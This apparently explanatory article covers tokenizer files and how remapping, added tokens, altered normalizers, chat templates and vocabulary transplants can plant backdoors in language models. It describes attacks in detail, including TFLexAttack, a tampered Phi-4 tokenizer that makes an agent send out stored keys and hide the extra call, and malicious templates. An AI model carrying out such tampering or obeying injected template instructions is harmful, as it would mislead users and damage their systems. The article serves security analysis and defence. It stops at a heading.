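# Tokenizer Changes and the Safety Behavior of Language Models

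## How a tokenizer connects text to a trained model

A language model's tokenizer converts text into a sequence of integers, called token IDs, and converts token IDs back into text. Each ID stands for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. An entry may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The rest of the model consists of its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts, and these work only on the IDs.

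The tokenizer is stored separately from the model's weights, usually in small text files distributed with them. Someone can edit it, replace it or pair it with the wrong version of a model without changing the weights. These changes may still affect the model's behavior, including whether it refuses a harmful request or treats quoted text as an instruction.

### From a sentence to token IDs and back

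OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's tokenizer library, uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" as its example. Encoding it with the vocabulary of the GPT-4o models returns six IDs: 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. They stand for "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", with each space included in the token for the word that follows it. GPT-4's older vocabulary also gives six tokens but splits the first word into "t", "ik" and "token".

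Hugging Face, which maintains widely used software for loading models, describes the stages of encoding in *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). A normalizer standardizes the text, for instance by putting it in lower case, though some tokenizers skip this. A pre-tokenizer splits the text into rough chunks, typically at spaces. The tokenization algorithm turns the chunks into IDs, and a post-processor adds any markers the model requires at the start or end.

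The model first looks up each ID in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. For ID 382, it retrieves row 382, a vector that training has shaped to be useful wherever " is" appears. The model doesn't use the ID after this lookup. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *The Transformer*, the model then combines each vector with information about its position and passes the results through a stack of identical blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more, in which the vectors for different positions influence one another.

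At the top of the stack a second matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns the last vector into a prediction. It too has one row per vocabulary entry. If *h* is the final vector and *u*ᵢ is the output row for ID *i*, the model gives that ID the score *z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · *h*, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible output tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a survey of vocabulary faults in published models, lists GPT-2 and Gemma among these, while Llama 3 uses separate matrices.

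The surrounding software picks an ID according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks an ID that marks the end of the reply. If one of the IDs is 2212, the decode step looks it up in the vocabulary and prints " great". The user sees only the decoded text, so a vocabulary error at this step would change the answer after the model had finished computing it.

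### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method of compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and failed on words outside them, such as new German compounds. Byte-pair encoding represents rare words as sequences of smaller pieces and keeps common words whole.

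The method starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often. Each merge adds one vocabulary entry and one merge rule, which is an instruction to join those two symbols wherever they appear side by side. Sennrich and colleagues use a toy corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Its eleven starting symbols are ten letters and an end-of-word mark (written · here). The table below shows the first five merges, and its last column applies each rule in turn to "lowest", which is not in the corpus.

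| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "lowest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | l o w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l o w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | l o w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo w est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | low est· |

(At the first step, three pairs each occur nine times, and the program merges the one it counted first.) The vocabulary now has sixteen entries, and the unseen word needs only two of them. Real tokenizers work the same way with tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, and most start from bytes instead of letters so that they can encode any text. The vocabularies in Land and Bartolo's survey range from 32,000 entries for Llama 2 to 256,000 for Gemma.

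A tokenizer encodes a new text by splitting it into the starting symbols and applying the merge rules in the order in which training found them. The procedure is deterministic, so a given text always produces the same sequence, called its canonical tokenization. The order of the rules determines the result, which can look odd. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing".

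Decoding looks up the text of each ID and joins the pieces, without using merge rules. If we number the sixteen tokens in the toy vocabulary from 0 in order of creation, starting with "l", "o" and "w", the canonical tokenization of "lowest" is 15, 13. The sequence 14, 2, 13 ("lo", "w", "est·") decodes to the same word, and so do ten others, including the one that spells out every character, for a total of twelve.

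Vieira and colleagues write the two steps as functions. The encoder τ takes a text σ to a token sequence, and the decoder κ takes a token sequence δ to a text. Encoding and then decoding always recovers the text:

κ(τ(σ)) = σ

The reverse, τ(κ(δ)) = δ, holds only when δ is canonical. The round-trip test checks whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it, encoding the result, and comparing the new IDs with the original ones.

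The asymmetry matters because training text is tokenized with τ, so the model is trained only on canonical sequences, however large the corpus. Non-canonical sequences are still valid input, since every ID in them has an embedding row. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models handle them better than this training would suggest.

### What the weights hold

The numbering of tokens is arbitrary. OpenAI's guide encodes "2 + 2 = 4" with several of the company's vocabularies, and the equals sign with its leading space has the ID 796 for the GPT-3 models, 284 for GPT-4 and 314 for GPT-4o. If someone shuffled all the token IDs of a trained model and reordered the rows of its embedding and unembedding matrices to match, the model would treat every text exactly as before.

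However, shuffling the vocabulary without also shuffling the rows breaks the model. Training fits each row to the contexts in which its ID appeared, so the weights depend on one assignment of IDs to text. They contain no copy of that assignment. Row 382, for example, is a list of numbers that doesn't include the string " is". Land and Bartolo could identify entries that a model had rarely seen in training from the size or direction of their vectors, but these properties indicate how much training a row received and don't reveal its text. The software relies on the tokenizer's files to match IDs to text, and it will generally accept any ID for which a row exists, so a wrong assignment doesn't necessarily cause an error message.

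*Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post by NVIDIA's security testers, makes a similar point and adds that a tokenizer should be a bijection, a one-to-one mapping between strings and IDs. This can be true of the vocabulary list, where each entry should have its own ID, but not of whole texts, because "lowest" can be spelled in tokens twelve ways. NVIDIA notes that common loading software doesn't enforce the property even for the list.

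Safety training depends on the same assignment. It comes after pretraining (the first, long phase of training on general text) and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. The model receives the training examples as token IDs, usually canonical ones, and learns a tendency to produce certain IDs after certain others. Experiments are needed to determine whether that tendency carries over when the same request arrives as different IDs.

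### The files, and who edits them

Hugging Face's software stores a tokenizer mainly in `tokenizer.json`, which holds the vocabulary with its IDs, the merge rules, any tokens added later, and the settings for the stages of encoding. A second file, `tokenizer_config.json`, specifies which kind of tokenizer to build. Some models split the contents further. For example, Hugging Face's test repository *tiny-qwenimage-pipe* has separate files for merge rules, added tokens and special tokens. The merge rules file is by far the largest of these, at 1.67 megabytes.

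Chat models also need a chat template, a short script that arranges the messages of a conversation into one prompt. It inserts control tokens, reserved entries that mark structure such as the start of a turn. Depending on the tokenizer's settings, ordinary text may also produce these tokens. The template may be stored in `tokenizer_config.json` or in its own file, `chat_template.jinja`. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* advises customers who bring their own models to Amazon's cloud to use only one of these locations. The template has to match the format used in training. A mismatch usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*.

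People who run models on their own machines often use GGUF, a format that packs everything into a single file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, still keeps the tokenizer separate from the weights, in a metadata block that comes before them. One field lists the tokens in order of ID, others hold the merge rules and the chat template, and another labels each token by type, such as normal, control or unused. For many models, the conversion tool copies the tokens from `tokenizer.json`, so a later correction to that file won't reach the GGUF file unless somebody converts the model again. The specification also warns that tokenizing with this embedded vocabulary may be less accurate than using the original tokenizer.

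The model's publisher first writes these files, normally training the tokenizer before the model and on a smaller dataset. Publishers also edit the files after release. For example, the Gemma team issued a fix after Land and Bartolo reported that Gemma's tokenizer was splitting up special tokens for HTML tags, so that text could never produce them.

Other developers may reuse a finished tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's, and NVIDIA says that hundreds of derivative models can share one tokenizer. Developers who fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes, can change the files again. A function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* updates a model and its tokenizer from a second tokenizer that the user chooses. Outsiders can also propose changes. Hugging Face's *Template writing* encourages readers to submit a chat template for a model that lacks one, even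 if the model belongs to someone else. Users can edit the files on their own disks without special skill. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, documents a command that copies a GGUF file and gives the copy a new chat template or new special tokens.

This mainly concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that serves a model only through its own website controls both the tokenizer and the model. An open-weight model passes through a supply chain, the series of people, files and services between the publisher and the application that runs it, and the tokenizer can change at any step.

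Most such edits have legitimate purposes, and some are necessary. The security concern is a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a system misbehave on a chosen trigger and act normally otherwise. An edited vocabulary or chat template could create one in a file that people can read and alter with a text editor, although writers on backdoors often assume that the change is in the weights.

The connection between text and weights can go wrong in several ways. In the table, "input" means the IDs the model receives, and "output" means the IDs it produces or the text decoded from them.

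| Kind of token or change | What is different | Do the weights change? | Input or output affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remapped | The text that an existing ID stands for | No | Either or both, depending on whether the altered vocabulary serves for encoding, decoding or both |
| Added | The vocabulary gains entries, sometimes copied from another model | Yes, by new embedding rows at least | Both |
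| Control | Which text can turn into a reserved token, or where the chat template places one | No | Mainly input; output too if software acts on control tokens in a reply |
| Under-trained | Nothing after release; training rarely or never used the entry | No | Input when the token appears in a prompt; output when the model should produce it |
| Removed | The vocabulary loses an entry, or software blocks its ID | Not necessarily; the old row may stay in place unused | Input, where text falls back on smaller pieces; output, where the model can no longer use the token |
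| Retokenized | The sequence of IDs for a text, with the vocabulary intact | No | Input |

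## Remapped tokens: changing which text an ID stands for

Remapping changes the text that an existing token ID stands for without changing the model's weights. If the change affects encoding, the model receives different text from what the user wrote. If it affects decoding, the model receives the user's words and generates its usual answer, but the people and programs that receive its output get a different one.

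The functions from Vieira and colleagues, the encoder τ and the decoder κ, make the difference exact for a text σ. Let *M* stand for the model, which takes the IDs of a prompt and produces the IDs of a reply. The user of an unaltered system receives

κ(*M*(τ(σ)))

An encoding-side change replaces the encoder τ with an altered encoder τ′, so the user receives κ(*M*(τ′(σ))). A decoding-side change replaces the decoder κ with κ′, so the user receives κ′(*M*(τ(σ))). The encoder and decoder usually take their vocabulary from one file, so a single edit can change both. *M* is the same in every case, so checking only the weights will not reveal the change.

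### NVIDIA's "deny" and "allow" example

NVIDIA illustrates both cases with the sentence "deny all unauthorized users" and the tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 Google model that people mainly use to classify text. Each word has one ID, and the IDs 101 and 102 mark the start and end of the sentence.

| Vocabulary | IDs the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
| "deny" remapped | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |

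In the original vocabulary, 3499 stands for "allow". The edit gives "deny" the same ID. When a user types "deny", the model looks up row 3499, which was trained on sentences containing "allow". Nothing else in the sequence indicates that the user typed "deny", so the model processes the instruction as one to allow all unauthorized users.

After this edit, two strings share the ID 3499 and no string has 9772. Decoding becomes ambiguous because the software could print either word for 3499, and a user who saw "allow" in place of "deny" might notice. Swapping the two entries would remove the ambiguity by giving every string its own ID again. Text that was encoded and immediately decoded would then return unchanged, even though the model would process each word as its opposite. So the one-to-one mapping that NVIDIA asks for is necessary but not sufficient, because the vocabulary must also match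 the model's weights.

In the decoding case, suppose the model reads a request correctly and outputs ID 9772, which originally stood for "deny", but the altered tokenizer turns it into "allow". A person reading the screen gets the wrong answer, and so does any program that acts on the text, such as one that grants access to accounts. Someone who inspected the IDs would find the correct decision. NVIDIA points out that if a log holds only the input and output text, investigators may not be able to work out what went wrong.

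This is a worked example, not an experiment. NVIDIA gives the ID sequences but doesn't show how any model responds to them, and BERT isn't a chat model, so it wouldn't write a reply.

An attacker can also change the model's input without remapping any entry, by altering the normalizer, which standardizes text before the tokenizer splits it. The altered normalizer can replace one string with another, which the unchanged vocabulary then encodes. *When Tokenizers Drift*, a report by Verma and Zhang from the security company Trend Micro, describes a demonstration with a store's customer support chatbot. With altered normalizer settings, a "yes" led the system to download a harmless file made for testing antivirus software. The software around the chatbot was deliberately naive and ran any reply that looked like a command, so the result depended on that design as much as on the tokenizer.

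### The lexical backdoors of 2023

Researchers had measured the effect of remapping on working models before NVIDIA published its analysis. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TFLexAttack, a method for adding a backdoor to a language model without training. Earlier backdoors needed training, either on poisoned data or through fine-tuning, which took time and changed the weights.

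Their threat model, meaning their assumptions about what the attacker has and can do, is that the attacker can download a public model and inspect all of it but has neither its training data nor the money to train anything. The attacker replaces the tokenizer with an altered one and publishes the result in a model repository, as a web service or as a browser extension, perhaps advertising it as the best available for some task. The victim is anyone who adopts it. The published model has the same structure and parameters as the original.

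TFLexAttack has two versions. Substitution swaps a trigger word with another word in the vocabulary, so the model receives the other word instead of the trigger. This can turn praise into criticism, but it works less well when the rest of the sentence needs the trigger. For example, a translation that drops a person's name is visibly wrong. Insertion keeps the trigger and makes the tokenizer add one or more tokens before or after it, such as an adjective next to a politician's name. Insertion isn't possible for every word. It didn't work for "U.S.", because the tokenizers already split it into single characters.

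Huang and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text as positive or negative, and the triggers were mostly words such as "good" and "great". In named entity recognition, it picks out the names of people, places and organizations, and the triggers included "Reuters" and "World Cup". In English-to-German translation, the triggers were the names of American politicians. The researchers count nine models, three for each task, although BERT appears in two tasks. In the table, AUC and F1 measure accuracy, and a perfect system scores 100 on each.

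| Task | Models | Success of substitution | Success of insertion | Largest loss on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 78% to 87% | 70% to 97% | 1.2 points of AUC with substitution, 4.5 with insertion |
| Named entity recognition | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | 100% | 80% to 92% | 0.2 points of F1 with substitution, 4.3 with insertion |
| Translation | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | 100% | 100% | None |

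For each task, the models use three tokenization algorithms, including byte-pair encoding, and the attack worked on all of them. This would be expected if the weakness lies in the lookup from text to ID, which all tokenizers share.

Some of the success rates are less impressive than they look. Substitution defeated entity recognition every time because, as Huang and colleagues explain, the name was no longer in the model's input, so no model could have found it. Sentiment rates were lower, probably because a review usually contains other words that reveal the writer's opinion. The sentiment tests may also have been small. Every success rate on the movie reviews is a multiple of 1/32, which would fit a set of 32 trigger sentences, where one sentence would change the rate by about three points.

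The losses on clean text matter more for judging whether a victim would notice. Substitution lowered the sentiment classifiers' AUC by 0.74 points on average. Insertion lowered it more, and the loss generally grew with the number of inserted words, because each insertion takes over vocabulary fragments that the tokenizer may also use for ordinary words. With three inserted words, RoBERTa's AUC on restaurant and laptop reviews fell from 94.35 to 89.86. The translation scores didn't change, but Huang and colleagues computed them on sentences that didn't contain the targeted names.

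On sentences containing the names, translation quality fell by less than one point of BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation) after substitution and by 2.4 to 5.5 points after insertion. The rest of each sentence was mostly correct. In one example, the German version of a headline about Hillary Clinton's lead in a poll attributed the lead to an unnamed ordinary person.

These systems were mostly classifiers and translators. GPT-2 can generate text, but here it only labeled names. None of them had safety training or could output a refusal. The experiments show that a model will process the IDs it gets and that the change can be narrow enough to leave most other text unaffected, but not whether a chat model would refuse more or less often.

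### One changed string in a tool-using agent

Later work examined decoding and agents, which are models that act through tools. To open a web page or run a program, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software reads this text and carries out the call. That software normally has access only to the decoded text, not to the model's probabilities or token IDs.

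In May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer published *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), which demonstrated remapping by changing the string attached to one ID in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The model still predicted that ID in the same places, but the decoder printed the new string. One such edit sent the agent's web requests through a server under someone else's control, and another turned a harmless file command into a destructive one. A third added an unrequested tool call to every call the model made. In the most serious version, the extra call sent out the passwords and access keys stored on the machine.

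Safety training cannot prevent this because the substitution happens after Phi-4 has generated a harmless action. Phi-4 might well refuse if a user asked it to delete the file or give away the keys, but no user makes such a request in these cases.

Divyanshu reports that replacing a single string has the same effect in all three file formats tested. Models in the SafeTensors and ONNX formats normally load their vocabulary from `tokenizer.json`, while GGUF files store it in their metadata. The demonstration includes no success rates, but they matter less here than for most attacks because decoding is a lookup that gives the same result every time. How often the model predicts the altered token where the attacker needs it would vary between models and tasks.

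The user may also see the change, because the decoder treats tool calls and chat replies alike and the altered text can appear in both. After the file command, the model reported success and named the destructive command in its reply. Hiding the stolen keys took a further step, in which the outside server sent back an instruction not to mention the second call. The two sides of the tokenizer are also harder to separate in an agent than in a single exchange, because the results of a tampered tool call return as new input, and the model may then be working from material that the attacker supplied.

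### What is known about refusals

Divyanshu mentions that others had already modified tokenizers "to change refusals" and to increase token usage, but doesn't name the work. The remark about token usage fits Verma and Zhang, who altered the merge rules of five small models and roughly doubled the number of tokens per character. They also warn that swapping the IDs of the tokens that mark system, user and assistant text may lead a model to ignore or bypass its safety instructions. They didn't measure refusals, and their five models (GPT-2 and others of its generation) had no safety training.

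No published study appears to have measured how remapping vocabulary entries changes a safety-trained chat model's refusals. The nearest tests on chat models alter the chat template. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports success rates of up to 100% on six open and three closed models, using instructions hidden in the template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) also changes model behavior without altering the weights. These results support the general claim that files outside the weights can control a safety-trained model. They are weak evidence about remapping, because a template can add whole sentences of instructions to the prompt, while a remapped entry affects only the places where one token occurs.

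The mechanism allows some inferences. A decoding-side change can reword a refusal or cut it short, but it can't supply the information the model withheld, because the model never generated it. An encoding-side change can make a model misread a harmless request as harmful and refuse it. It could also make the model misread a harmful request as harmless and accept it, though the answer would then tend to address the harmless version.

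Rules that developers write into the prompt are probably more exposed to remapping than rules learned in training, since they pass through the encoder every time. NVIDIA's "deny all unauthorized users" is one such rule, and changing one ID reverses its meaning. How often this would happen in a real chat model is an open question.

### Whether a tampered tokenizer is a backdoor

A backdoor must be hidden, act on a chosen trigger and leave other behavior normal. The lexical attacks of 2023 have a clear trigger, since the attacker picks particular words and the model misbehaves when they appear in the input. This matches Huang and colleagues' description of a backdoor, in which predefined patterns in the text steer the output. NVIDIA's altered "deny" also qualifies as a backdoor.

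HiddenLayer's edits are less clearly backdoors. Their trigger is a token that the model itself produces, so the attacker doesn't need to send any input. In the version that adds a tool call, the trigger appears whenever the agent uses a tool. An edit that takes effect this often is closer to ordinary sabotage than to a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, although an agent that uses no tools would seem normal.

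A remapped vocabulary entry is also a crude trigger, because the decoder prints the same string for an ID in every context. The entry can't be set to take effect only on a certain date or for a certain user. Backdoors trained into the weights can depend on such conditions, and so can chat templates, which are small programs.

`tokenizer.json` is plain text, so anyone can open it and find the altered line among tens of thousands of others. In practice, few people read the file or, outside an audit, compare it with the publisher's original. The effects can be easier to notice than the altered line, as when Phi-4 named the wrong command in its reply.

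Normal behavior survived almost completely in the substitution tests and somewhat less well in the insertion tests. HiddenLayer published no comparable figures for Phi-4. In general, a remapped entry affects every text that uses it, so the collateral damage will be small for a rare word but may be large for a common fragment.

By this definition, a tampered tokenizer can be a backdoor, as it was in the 2023 attacks. The backdoor is in the deployed system, not the model. The same weights behave properly with the right tokenizer, so replacing the tokenizer file removes the backdoor.

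### The objection that an attacker needs write access

NVIDIA's analysis assumes an attacker with enough privileges to modify the tokenizer file. Someone with that much access could often replace the weights or install malicious software instead, so being able to modify the tokenizer may add little to the danger.

The objection is weaker when the attacker publishes the model. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the attacker edits a private copy and the victim downloads it, without the attacker breaking into the victim's system. Verma and Zhang describe the same route, using a cloned repository with a name close to the original's. Divyanshu wrote that a tampered file passes through normal distribution because it has the same structure as a legitimate one (quoted in Culafi, 2026, *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak*, on the news site Dark Reading).

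Attackers have distributed malicious models through public uploads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two sources, with 2,428 downloads in total (some people may be counted more than once). The attacks used altered chat templates and, in the larger campaign, a malicious program stored at the end of the model file. One template told the model to begin every answer with a command that a user might copy and run. The scan is evidence that people download tampered model packages, but these attackers didn't rely on remapped tokens. Researchers have demonstrated remapping, but nobody has reported it in a real attack.

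Huang and colleagues suggested that repositories could authenticate the people who publish models. This would stop some impostors but not someone who takes over a genuine account. Antipov (2026) reported in *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro* that specialists had shown how easily an outsider could take over the account behind Kokoro, an open model found in tools that Google, NVIDIA and Intel use. There was no record of anyone distributing a substitute model that way.

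NVIDIA describes another route, through cached files. Loading software keeps a local copy of the tokenizer and often reuses it without telling the user. An attacker could alter that copy, or direct the software to a different one, after the victim has checked the original download. The attacker could also change the file while engineers assemble the application for deployment. These routes only partly answer the objection, because the attacker still needs some access to the victim's systems, and NVIDIA expects remapping to follow an earlier intrusion. It advises checking the file when the software loads it, not only in storage.

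Developers who fine-tune a model usually keep its vocabulary, and training doesn't regenerate it, so Divyanshu warns that a tampered tokenizer carries over into models derived from the altered one. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, a commentary from the consultancy ControlPlane, notes that developers downloaded Hugging Face's tokenizer library 167 million times in April 2026. That figure measures how widely the software is used, not how many people would receive a tampered file. An altered copy affects those who download it or build on it, while users of the publisher's version are safe unless the attacker has reached that too. Nobody seems to have traced how far a tampered vocabulary would spread.

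An attacker who could change any file might still choose the tokenizer file, because editing it takes only a text editor and no knowledge of machine learning, and because security checks have concentrated on malicious code, leaked secrets and altered weights. HiddenLayer's Kasimir Schulz told Dark Reading in May 2026 that no free public scanner existed for tokenizer tampering. The attack mostly threatens organizations that run models themselves. Culafi notes that it relies on changing local files, so it doesn't affect models that customers use through Hugging Face's hosted service.

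## Added tokens and the transfer of vocabulary between models

Remapping uses rows that a model already has, but a new token normally needs its own row in the embedding and unembedding matrices, so adding one changes the weights as well as the tokenizer. Training that row from scratch is slow, so developers usually compute a starting value from existing rows. In some workflows, the computation starts with a row from another developer's model.

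### Why developers add tokens

Developers often add tokens to a model's vocabulary so that it can process another language more efficiently. A tokenizer trained mostly on English splits text in many other languages into small pieces, which makes that text slower and more expensive to process. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) found that only 1,569 of the 131,072 entries in the vocabulary of NVIDIA's Nemotron model contained characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. After they added 25,600 Hindi tokens, the average number of tokens per Hindi word fell from 1.95 to 1.25.

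Liquid AI, which makes small models for users' own devices, enlarged one model's vocabulary from about 65,000 entries to about 128,000. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, report that the new tokenizer encodes Hindi in 2.4 times fewer tokens and Thai in 4 times fewer. They estimate that the model writes these languages at least twice as fast.

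Developers also add tokens for special content. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) extends a vocabulary for online retail. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) adds thousands of tokens that represent the items a recommendation system can suggest. It also cites earlier systems whose new tokens call tools or represent visual concepts.

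Another reason to transfer vocabulary is to combine models. Merging two models means averaging their weights, which makes sense only if each row of the embedding matrix represents the same token in both. Matching vocabularies are also needed for distillation, which trains one model on another's token probabilities, and for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Neto, 2025) gives all three as uses for a tokenizer transplant, which gives one model vocabulary entries from another.

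### Where the new row comes from

Hugging Face's software by default starts every new row at the average of all existing rows, plus a little random variation. A more informative method averages the rows of the pieces that used to spell the new token. If the old tokenizer split token *t* into *n* pieces, the new row is

*e*ₜ = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

In the toy vocabulary described earlier, the row for a new token "lowest" would start halfway between the rows for "low" and "est·". Joshi and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of setting the starting values of new rows and found that methods based on the new token's pieces worked best. The best of these methods matched the default's results in less than a sixth of the training steps.

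A new token's output row affects the model even if nobody types the token. Each new row adds a term to the softmax denominator, which lowers the probability of every existing token. The probabilities fall only slightly if the new row scores low in every context, but a row that scores high in most contexts makes the model emit its token repeatedly, whatever the prompt.

More training normally corrects bad starting values. Liquid AI first trained only the new rows, on 600 billion tokens of text, and then the whole model on another 400 billion. The change of vocabulary had lowered the model's score on a set of benchmarks by 5.8 points, and the first stage recovered 4.8 of them. The larger vocabulary also renumbered the existing tokens, but Smith and colleagues moved the old rows to match, so the renumbering was harmless.

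Liquid AI did all of this before post-training, when developers usually do safety training. If someone instead adds tokens to a finished chat model, its safety training will not have included them. Research on vocabulary expansion has focused on accuracy and efficiency, so there is little evidence on whether a model still refuses harmful requests that contain the new tokens.

### The transplant step

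*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) distinguishes expansion, which keeps the whole original vocabulary, from replacement, which often discards some of it. Transplanting tokens from one model (the donor) to another (the receiver) can expand or replace the receiver's vocabulary.

Tokens that both models have are easy, because the receiver keeps its own rows for them. For a token *t* that only the donor has, Goddard and Neto first approximate the donor's row as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for a few shared tokens:

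*d*ₜ ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ *d*ⱼ

They then apply the same weights αⱼ to the receiver's rows for the same shared tokens:

*r*ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ *r*ⱼ

Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the weights by adding one shared token at a time. At each step, it picks the token that best accounts for what the current sum misses, then recalculates all the weights. Goddard and Neto recommend using up to 64 shared tokens. The method requires no training, and the two models' rows can differ in length because only the weights pass from one model to the other.

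This method assumes that separately trained models arrange their tokens in roughly the same pattern, so that rotating one model's rows would approximately give the other's. Goddard and Neto offer this assumption as a justification but don't prove that it holds in general. When they moved Llama 3's vocabulary into Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, NeMo's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 55.9% to 14.6%.

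They attribute the loss in math to how the tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 has tokens for groups of up to three digits, while Mistral NeMo splits numbers into single digits. Between two models that both use single digits, the GSM8K score fell by 5.6% of its original value, compared with 74% between Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo. A skill can evidently depend on how text was split during training. Refusing harmful requests might depend on it too, but their benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and language don't test this.

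The method is part of mergekit-tokensurgeon, an open-source tool, and developers use it for published models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes replacing the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens.

### Tokens that become active after a transplant

The rotation is only approximate, so the same weights can produce an unremarkable row in the donor and a very influential one in the receiver. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetric realizability in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*. They showed that someone could exploit it by adding a token that the donor almost never emits but the receiver emits often after an ordinary transplant.

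In their threat model, the attacker can only edit the donor's tokenizer and add a single row to its embeddings. The developer who downloads the donor performs the transplant with unmodified software. The attacker does not modify the receiver but needs its public weights to prepare the row. The attacker also chooses the string that the token prints.

The main experiment used five small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma, and Ministral. Each served as both donor and receiver for every other model, which gives 20 directed pairs. Further tests brought the total to 65 pairs and included models of up to 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gave each model 256 prompts from each of three sets (general instructions, reading questions and GSM8K) and measured the share of replies in which the planted token appeared at least once. They call this the sequence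 emission rate and mostly report the highest of the three rates.

On 10 of the 20 pairs, the rate reached at least 0.5 in the receiver and stayed at or below 0.05 in the donor. On three more, it reached at least 0.2 in the receiver under the same limit for the donor. Taking the highest of three rates favors the attack only slightly, since nine pairs would still pass if the three sets were averaged. The attack hardly worked on four other pairs, including both directions between the two Qwen models, with the receiver's rate staying below 0.02.

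The next table gives five of the pairs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The three values are for the receiver before any transplant, after an ordinary transplant, and after a transplant with the planted token.

| Receiver | Donor | Highest rate in receiver | Highest rate in donor | Receiver's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 29.06, 35.35, 50.24 |
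| Qwen2-0.5B | Ministral-3B | 1.00 | 0.004 | 18.02, 43.02, 734.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2-0.5B | 0.77 | 0.008 | 14.19, 28.95, 29.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.004 | 26.16, 596.41, 602.43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-3-1B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 26.16, 42.04, 42.02 |

The perplexities weaken the main result. On nine of the ten successful pairs, the ordinary transplant had already raised the receiver's perplexity by more than half, so a developer might well have discarded the model before the planted token could do harm. Liu and colleagues respond with six pairs, most from outside the group of 20, in which the ordinary transplant left the receiver usable. In these pairs, the planted token's rate was between 0.91 and 1.00. However, most of the six combine two models from the same family, whose vocabularies probably overlap so much that a developer would have less reason to do a transplant.

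One copy of Gemma-2-2B was the donor for 13 receivers from five model families. Its original weights were the same each time, but each receiver needed its own planted row. Averaged over the three prompt sets, the rate was above 0.99 in eight receivers and above 0.68 in ten, and it never exceeded 0.03 in the donor. In another test, a single donor carried five planted tokens for five receivers, and every receiver emitted at least one of the five in every reply to at least one prompt set.

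Ordinary token additions don't seem to cause this effect. When Liu and colleagues instead gave the added token a random row in tests on two model pairs, the receivers never emitted it, even when the row was unusually large. Besides orthogonal matching pursuit, the effect appeared with three other methods that reuse a donor's weights in the receiver.

These experiments measured unwanted output. In the worst case, a model only repeated the planted token. In other cases, the model inserted an insult into its working on a math problem or added a short tag to an otherwise normal answer. Such a tag could let an outsider recognize a system built from the tampered donor. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the receivers became more willing to answer harmful requests. A token in the middle of a reply doesn't obviously make a model comply with such requests, although nobody seems to have checked.

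The planted token can be called a backdoor when one examines the donor model, which behaves normally, because the transplant acts as the trigger. Its effect on the receiver is closer to sabotage, since that model misbehaves on a large share of prompts after the transplant.

### Earlier backdoors in a single row

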